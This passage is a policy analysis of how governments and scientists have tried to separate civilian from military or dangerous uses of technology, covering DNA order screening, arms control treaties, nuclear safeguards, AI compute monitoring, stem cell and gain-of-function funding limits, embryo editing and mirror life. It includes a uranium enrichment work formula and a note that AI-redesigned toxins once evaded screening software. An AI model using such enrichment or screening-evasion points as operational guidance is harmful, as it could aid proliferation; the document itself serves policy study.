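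The lag seems to have shrunk between 2025 and mid-2026, according to AISI's figures. Mozilla finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, so open models would catch up if those rates continued. But a company that restricts access to its model may slow imitators, who couldn't train on its answers. Government policy may matter more. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the lag could grow considerably if the final rules covered published weights.

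### What the user still has to buy

Unlike a hacker, someone who wants to build a virus needs DNA, and most laboratories order it from companies that make it to specification. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious.

This check doesn't depend on what any AI model knows or refuses to answer, so it keeps working when an open-weight model catches up. It also leaves nearly all useful biology unaffected. A researcher who orders a piece of a dangerous virus for vaccine work may have to fill in some forms but, unlike users of a filtered model, doesn't lose the tool altogether. Governments have long used the same principle to control nuclear material.

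The weakness of screening is that it doesn't cover all DNA synthesis. It began as a voluntary practice, and the companies that formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 agreed on common standards, but others never joined. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, and in 2025 the White House ordered a revision of those rules. People who make DNA on benchtop machines could also avoid screening unless the manufacturers build it into the machines.

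The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Companies can lower that risk a lot by telling each other, or the police, about the orders they refuse.

Better AI can also make the screening itself less effective. Software that looks for known sequences may miss a protein that has the same function but a different sequence, and protein-design tools are good at producing such proteins. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software then in use. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. These were computer tests, and nobody made the toxins. Screening companies will have to keep updating their software as design tools improve,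 so even this safeguard depends partly on the pace of AI.

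## Treaties and safeguards that separate civilian from military technology

Screening DNA orders is a small example of trying to stop a technology's military use while leaving its civilian use alone. Governments have tried the same with much larger technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this has worked for some, such as long-range missiles, and hardly ever for others, such as satellites. They start from a problem in every arms control agreement. Each side wants to see enough to catch the other cheating, but an inspector who sees that much may also learn military and commercial secrets.

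Two properties of a technology affect how hard this problem is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. A battleship's heavy guns and armour make it easy to tell from a freighter. A fermenter looks the same whether it is making vaccines or growing a biological weapon. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions go through the same development, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other.

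Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and military organisations, and it determines what monitoring would expose. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn a lot about a country's nuclear industry but very little about its tanks, whereas inspectors who visit a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn how the country makes all its other drones.

The two properties give four combinations. The table includes the number of cases that Vaynman and Volpe found of each:

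| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases) | Modest prospects, with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft, tanks (16 cases) |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites, biotechnology (5 cases) |

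To build the data set, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons since about 1760. They combined several existing lists and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, and they split some of these by period or type to make 29 cases. They scored each case as high or low on both properties, then searched histories and declassified documents for signs that these properties had shaped the negotiations.

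The cases mostly fit this pattern. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone". It is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. States often reached agreements on widely used weapons that are easy to recognise, and eight of those agreements did not use inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, limited the tonnage of warships and left each country's intelligence services to watch the others' shipyards.

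The 29 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, and only five are in the dead zone. One of those five is motor vehicles, which few governments have ever wanted to limit. Counting the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the theory is also a bit generous, since the theory predicted no agreement at all.

### Rockets and satellites

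The most convincing cases are two technologies that changed category while the negotiating rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft with the same boosters and from the same sites as its missiles, so the Americans wanted inspectors to cover both programs. The Soviets refused and the talks failed.

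By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. This let American analysts tell the two apart in satellite photographs. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and it signed limits on missiles with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1979.

Civilian and military satellites became harder to tell apart over time. The early ones did one job each, and in 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for checking compliance. Later spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, and the same ability could be used to wreck them. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed. Bad relations can't fully explain this, because the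 same governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, during the first round.

The missile agreements separated military from civilian rockets only at deployment. They did not restrict knowledge, and anyone who can put a satellite into orbit knows most of what it takes to build a long-range missile. Supplier countries have coordinated their export controls on missile technology since 1987, with mixed results. In 1989, India tested its Agni missile, whose first stage was based on that of a civilian space launcher.

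A separation that works technically can still end for political reasons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The treaty lapsed even though it had become no harder to tell a missile from a space launcher.

### Where nuclear power and nuclear weapons share a path

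Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, and the technology has few uses. Power stations and bombs both start from uranium, of which only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for either use.

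Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed with a share *f* of uranium-235 into P kilograms of product with a share *p*, leaving W kilograms of waste with a share *w*, the work is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

One kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units if the waste contains 0.3%. Most of that work comes early:

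| Enriched to | Share of the work for 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 74% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

This is because the plant has to process so much material at the start. Making that one kilogram takes more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium, but only 27 kilograms of reactor fuel. A country with a large stock of fuel and its own centrifuges is therefore much closer to a bomb than the figure of 4% suggests.

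The other route uses plutonium, which forms in the fuel of any working uranium reactor. To use it in a bomb, a country has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel at a reprocessing plant. Some countries do this for civilian reasons, to recycle the plutonium as fuel.

A country can run a nuclear power station without its own enrichment or reprocessing plants if it buys fuel abroad and leaves the spent fuel untouched. Most attempts to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons depend on this. Reactors are widely available, but suppliers try to keep enrichment and reprocessing rare.

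### Inspectors and fuel suppliers

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They look above all for enough missing material to make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These safeguards give other countries warning if a country diverts material, but can't physically prevent it from doing so.

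Governments accept nuclear inspections partly because inspectors learn little about anything outside the nuclear industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to spy on the West's nuclear industry. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the discussions that the officials worried about any other secrets. The officials also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

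Fuel gives suppliers more direct leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 31 countries with working power reactors but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type. Since 1978, the United States has exported nuclear technology only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the other exporters, adopted the same rule in 1992. Some American agreements go further. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel at all, and Taiwan later did the same (Cleary, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*).

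A civilian programme can hinder a military one, as happened in Sweden. In the late 1940s, Swedish planners intended to generate electricity and get plutonium for bombs as a by-product. By 1963, officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched American uranium would be cheaper. But this fuel came with American inspections, and the reactors produced lower-quality plutonium. The United States kept the uranium's price low to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but by then building one would have put its electricity plans at risk.

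Taiwan faced the same problem in 1977, when the United States objected to its nuclear activities. Most officials at one meeting said Taiwan had to give in, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel.

### Whether civilian nuclear programmes lead to bombs

Political scientists disagree about how well these treaties and safeguards work. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another peaceful nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

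Miller looked at power reactors instead. The unit in these data is one country in one year, from 1954 to 2000, and the question is whether that country started a weapons programme in the following year. The percentages below are Miller's, and the numbers of programmes follow from them:

| Status of power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
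| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or being built | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or being built | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

By the first comparison, countries with reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme, and by the second they were two and a half times as likely. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a power station. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for such differences. Seven linked nuclear energy to a lower chance of starting a weapons programme, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. In one of the other two models, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while countries with an industrial base had more than seven times the odds of those without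 one.

This is good evidence against the old belief that power stations usually lead to bombs. It can't exclude a moderate effect, because it is based on just 15 weapons programmes, only four of which began in a country that had a power reactor or was building one. One of the four is Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor by the time it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, the estimated effect in the simplest model falls by a quarter.

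Miller's comparison of success rates is just as fragile. Of the countries that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. If we count North Korea as having an energy programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

Miller argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Sixty declassified American intelligence assessments offer some support for this. Analysts underestimated a country's weapons programme 51.5% of the time if it had no power reactors, but only 14.8% of the time if it had some or was building them. But they weren't much more accurate about the second group, because they overestimated 48.1% of those programmes. The United States also sanctioned countries with energy programmes more often, in 29% of the years in which they were pursuing a bomb,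 compared with 8.9% for those without.

### How both findings can be right

Fuhrmann and Miller measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller lists them, and the list includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. All five tried to get nuclear weapons at some point, according to the data that Miller uses. They therefore count as countries with civilian cooperation in Fuhrmann's study and as countries without an energy programme in Miller's. (The list doesn't say which of them signed before they started on a bomb.)

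The choice of measure also matters for India, which made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann's study covers research reactors, but Miller's leaves them out.

So the training, research reactors and contacts that come with cooperation may well help a weapons programme, while a commercial power station adds little and makes the country easier to watch and punish. Some of Fuhrmann's result could also reflect reverse causation, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for peaceful help. Neither study can fully separate these explanations.

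Miller's result suggests that delaying a country's nuclear power stations would do little to delay its bomb, because a determined government can take a more direct route. Israel and North Korea built reactors to make plutonium without having a power station. In 1983 the CIA thought Iraq could not get a bomb by the 1990s without a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead pursued uranium enrichment, mostly in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991.

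The political barriers have also failed several times. Before the United States took a harder line on the spread of the bomb in 1964, France had chosen a reactor design that would produce plutonium for weapons. India, Pakistan and South Africa used their energy programmes to justify building fuel plants, which they then used for weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other interests seemed more important.

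Miller's statistics end in 2000, and events since then support both sides. The United Arab Emirates, Belarus, Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt have all begun building their first power reactors since 2009, and none is known to have started a weapons programme. But Iran defended its enrichment plants as part of a civilian programme, although its only nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Inspectors had measured the build-up for years, so the safeguards gave warning, but diplomacy and sanctions had not stopped it. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites that month.

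Suppliers may also be losing their leverage. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, the United States can do less to enforce the rules as its nuclear industry declines. Taiwan shut its last working reactor in May 2025, so a threat to cut off its fuel would no longer put much pressure on it.

### Chemicals and microbes

Chemical weapons are harder to separate from civilian industry because so many factories could make them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of some inks and is one step away from mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restricts materials and production but not knowledge. It bans toxic chemicals unless their type and amount fit a peaceful purpose. Companies must declare the riskier chemicals above certain quantities, and international inspectors visit the plants.

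Armies make little use of poison gas, but the chemical industry supplies almost everyone. Vaynman and Volpe found that this mix affected the negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, because companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Member states still destroyed all the world's declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

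The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against governments that lie or use chemicals too common to restrict. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it declared, but international investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. No treaty could ban chlorine outright, because cities need it to treat their water. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

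The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 separates civilian from military work almost entirely by purpose. Members may keep and study dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective reasons but not for weapons, and the convention has no standing body to verify their purpose. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

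Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that later negotiations on verification failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defence against biological attack. Distinguishability and integration partly explain why these disputes were so hard to settle. Governments can still check some materials, such as DNA orders, but this falls well short of verifying what a whole country is doing.

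### Large computing clusters

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from the outside, and armies and companies will both use AI so widely that neither will want to let foreign inspectors examine it.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper by an OpenAI employee, goes into more detail by looking at four stages of development:

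- Inputs are the data, algorithms and computing power. Computers bought for climate research can also run military simulations.
- Capabilities are what the trained model can do. One that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help to sort casualties on a battlefield.
- Use cases are the products that developers build around the model. Software for planning a company's deliveries can plan an army's supplies.
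- Deployment covers who uses the product and under what rules. An army may need special hardware, testing and contracts, and the more this costs, the easier it is to tell its systems from civilian ones.

Hickey thinks it is hard to tell civilian from military intentions by looking at the inputs to AI, but considers computing power the most promising input to monitor. Daley gives practical reasons for this. The largest AI models train on clusters of thousands of advanced chips, which fill buildings, use a lot of electricity and depend on a fragile supply chain with few producers. This makes a cluster a bit like a missile silo. But the same cluster may also run commercial products and intelligence work, so inspecting it would expose as much as inspecting a biotechnology plant. Daley therefore places large clusters between silo-based missiles and biological weapons.

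Vaynman and Volpe were more pessimistic. They left computers out of their main data because a computer isn't a weapon, but when they quickly scored the excluded technologies, they put high-performance computers in the worst category. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because detecting a huge cluster is fairly easy, while finding out what its owners are doing with it is much harder.

Daley tests the idea on a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Chips could keep cryptographic records proving how much computing they had done without revealing the details. A long series of these records might still reveal how often a company runs experiments, and better AI would extract more from them. The monitored country would then want to share less information, which would leave more doubt about cheating,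 and critics in the other country would demand more access.

Talks on banning nuclear tests ran into a similar problem. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union had offered three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that it reveals only the answer to the agreed question, and so that the monitored country can check this for itself. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government.

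A more basic objection is that copying software leaves no physical trace. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can show what harm an AI model could do. Every new bomb also needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone with one copy of a model can make another at almost no cost. Daley accepts part of this, and says that detecting a banned training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

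The objection is close to decisive against any treaty that depends on counting finished models. It is weaker against limits on training, which takes a large cluster and a lot of time, and against limits on running thousands of copies at once, since each copy needs computing power. But a computing threshold goes out of date much faster than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that nuclear inspectors look for, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and reasoning models can also improve their answers by computing for longer.

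Monitoring clusters wouldn't separate civilian from military AI in any case, because a limit on training applies to the whole model. To restrict only military use, governments would have to regulate a later stage. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when possession can't be verified, as governments did in 1925 when they banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Under such a rule, other countries can react only after somebody has broken it, and violations could be hard to prove. If governments banned drones from choosing human targets on their own, investigators might have to work out from the wreckage whether a pilot or the software had picked the target.

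## Withholding money or permission from one branch of biology

Arms control treaties bind governments, but funders and scientists can also try to hold back a technology, usually at a much earlier stage. In biology, they have several times held back one line of research while the rest of the field continued, either by refusing to fund it or by agreeing that nobody should do it. The effects of withholding money are easier to measure because a funding limit usually starts on a known date in one country, which lets researchers compare that country with others.

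### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Getting them meant destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep growing in the laboratory) but not on new ones. States, companies and private donors could still pay for research on any line.

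The limits on federal funding still hindered stem cell research. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them a poor basis for therapies. Researchers who used private money for new lines and federal money for approved ones had to run two separate laboratories. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that this took so much time and money that he was limiting his work in the field.

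In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost. They traced the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, to see who was building on the discovery and where. The limits applied only to stem cells, so for comparison they did the same with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998 and spread abroad at similar rates until 2001, and a laboratory couldn't easily switch between them.

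The calculation compares two ratios. Suppose American and foreign scientists publish equally often in both fields before 2001. Afterwards, Americans still match foreigners in RNA interference but publish only half as much as they do on stem cells. The American shortfall is then 50%. The real estimates, which also adjust for each paper's age and the calendar year, were:

| Period | US shortfall in embryonic stem cell research |
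|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

In 2003, the worst year, American output was 40% of the level expected from the comparison. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Furman and colleagues estimate that output fell 35–40% short overall, mostly in the early years.

The August decision can't explain the drop in 2001, because papers in this field take six months to a year to appear. Before the 2000 election, nobody knew who would win, and the new administration then put funding applications on hold while it reviewed the policy. So some of the loss probably came from uncertainty about the rules.

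Rich universities recovered first. The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% elsewhere. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money came later, and no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. Foreign partners also helped, as papers that Americans wrote with them fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

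### How much the field lost

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans contributed 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a severe early shortfall hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, as well as a lasting loss in the work that the limits targeted most directly, making new cell lines. But that work was less than a tenth of all the research.

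Even the larger estimate implies a fairly short delay worldwide. If American output was 41% below its potential (the average for 2002–2007), Americans wrote 34% of all papers, and nobody abroad made up the difference, the world lost about 19% of the papers it would otherwise have produced. If the field was growing by 30% a year, that is about ten months of growth, from a policy that lasted seven and a half years. The true delay was probably shorter, because scientists abroad did step in. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where researchers saw American reluctance as their chance to catch up. Their extra work would also have made the American shortfall look bigger than it was.

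Legal restrictions seem to have had much more effect than the American funding limits. Vakili and colleagues sorted other countries by whether their rules on embryonic stem cells were flexible or constrained, and compared shares of world publications:

| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
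| Countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries' share was less than half their share in the other two fields. Some classifications are debatable. Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained, for example, while Furman and colleagues list it among the more permissive countries. But leaving Japan out gives a similar pattern, with shares of 7%, 19% and 15%. Public disapproval may explain part of the gap, since countries that pass strict laws probably also have fewer scientists who want to do the work.

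The effect on neighbouring research is less clear. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could move from embryonic cells to other kinds. But if many Americans had done so, American work on other stem cells would have grown and the gap would have looked larger. The smaller gap suggests that this work may have slipped too, perhaps because many laboratories used both kinds of cell.

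### A substitute that needed the original

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, at Kyoto University, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 their group and Thomson's both announced doing the same with human cells. Since this method needs no embryo, supporters of the 2001 limits said the limits had encouraged scientists to find an ethical alternative.

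The funding limits could have encouraged some American laboratories to look for a way to make stem cells without embryos, but Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan, where American funding rules didn't apply, succeeded first. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid destroying embryos, so moral objections did play a part, but they would have existed without Bush's policy. The scientific reasons to try also predated the policy. John Gurdon had shown in 1962 that the nucleus of a specialised frog cell could still direct the growth of a tadpole, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed something similar for mammals.

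Induced pluripotent stem cells also depended on research into the embryonic stem cells they were meant to replace. Yamanaka and Takahashi started with 24 genes, chosen largely because they were active or important in embryonic stem cells, and narrowed them down to four. To show that the human version worked, Yamanaka's and Thomson's teams both had to compare their cells with embryonic ones. Thomson argued in 2007 that the breakthrough had come despite the American restrictions. The method would most likely have arrived at about the same time without them, and a worldwide ban on embryonic stem cells might well have delayed it.

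### Viruses that researchers make more dangerous

A gain-of-function experiment gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading between mammals. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious.

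The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. Some of the ten were meant to adapt the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers needed the adapted virus to test drugs and vaccines. The pause's definition of the research it covered had included work that the government wanted to continue. In December 2017, a system of case-by-case review replaced the pause. By early 2019, the government had approved two bird flu projects of the kind that had started the controversy.

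The second American attempt, an executive order of 5 May 2025, went further and directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order came a day before a 2024 policy would have taken effect, and the White House had 120 days to write a replacement. Harvard Medical School told its scientists that any research meeting the order's definition was paused. That summer, the journal *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

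The White House missed its deadline for the new rules (Reason, 2025) and released them on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society if the work is intended to achieve, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct agent. An independent board must review borderline projects. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have set up this system and issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

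The new policy has two large exceptions. Privately funded work remains legal, although an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report it. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list of concerns. AI tools for biological design can therefore keep improving while the rules hold back the laboratory work.

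The White House said in 2025 that the order "does not impede productive biological research". Infectious disease experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the new policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Neither side has a measurement comparable to those in the stem cell studies. Twenty-one projects are too few for reliable statistics, and it is hard to know which later papers would have been published without the pause.

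It is also harder to tell which research the rules cover. A stem cell biologist knows before starting which cell line the experiment will use, but a virologist may find out only afterwards that a mutation made a virus more contagious. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that the earlier rules relied on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones focus on possible consequences. Focusing on consequences covers dangers that a list would miss. But under the new policy, an institution that fails to recognise banned work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years, so cautious universities may also drop research that is allowed.

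### Recombinant DNA

Scientists can also hold back research by agreement, without waiting for a funder or a law. The classic case began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours.

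As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the moratorium. Researchers had developed the main technique only a year earlier, so few laboratories could do these experiments, and most of the people involved knew each other. But nearly every molecular biologist wanted to use the method. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and ended the seven-month moratorium by agreeing to let most of the work resume under safety rules.

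The rules that followed had more effect than the moratorium. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, and human genes fell under some of the strictest requirements. When a Harvard team wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, it had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed. Instead of taking the gene from human cells, the new company Genentech and its partners built it from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated much more leniently. They made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, so the rules hardly delayed the product, though they held back one way of making it.

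NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested that most of the dangers had been overestimated. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists can stop briefly while they work out the risks, but it provides little evidence that they could have stopped for a decade.

### Edited embryos

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. At a summit in 2015, scientists from several countries said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until questions of safety and public support were settled. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

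In 2019, a group that included two of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing called for a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years, on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. No binding global agreement followed, but many countries already had their own laws. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy banned the practice, five of them with possible exceptions. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering trials of it.

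The rest of gene editing advanced quickly. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's blood-forming cells, and these edits aren't passed on to children. Embryo editing uses many of the same laboratory methods, but an edited embryo becomes a person only if a clinic transfers it to a womb. A law can ban that transfer without restricting research on blood cells, or even on embryos in a dish.

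Weak medical demand also helped. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help relatively few of them. Demand could grow if parents wanted to edit embryos to reduce disease risk in general or to change other traits. In 2025 at least two American start-ups said they were working towards heritable editing, and one had raised about $30 million. Several organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium that year.

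By late 2025, seven years after the first gene-edited babies were born, the only other publicly confirmed birth was a third child from He Jiankui's own experiment. Other scientists appear to have held back, but He kept the pregnancies secret, and others could do the same.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things use left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. None exists, and one could not evolve naturally, but scientists might eventually build one. Because immune systems, viruses and other enemies of bacteria evolved to recognise the normal forms, a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed.

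In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, with an accompanying 299-page technical report, that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that American, Chinese and European public funders had supported work toward such organisms, and that some of the scientists who had pursued this work now opposed it. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for rules to prevent anyone from creating them.

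Institutions have mostly supported limits on creating mirror life, though none of the following steps is a worldwide legal ban. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund the work, according to ECOticias. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The US policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal funding.

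Research toward mirror bacteria looks unusually easy to give up. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Mirror proteins, for example, last longer in the body, which could make them good drugs. Mirror bacteria could manufacture such molecules cheaply, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that chemists may be able to make enough without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

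There are also few groups to persuade. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) point out in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that others might try because they doubt the danger, trust their own containment or want a weapon.

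Banning only the last step could be too late for mirror organisms, unlike for edited embryos. Kalra and colleagues argue that there will be few reliable warning signs, and that once a mirror organism exists, containing it may be impossible. An effective limit would therefore have to apply earlier, to work that also has harmless uses. One candidate is building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure of RNA and more than 50 proteins that assembles a cell's proteins. Some scientists want to ban this, while others want a mirror ribosome as a research tool or to produce mirror proteins. Another proposal would let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but not anything approaching a whole genome.

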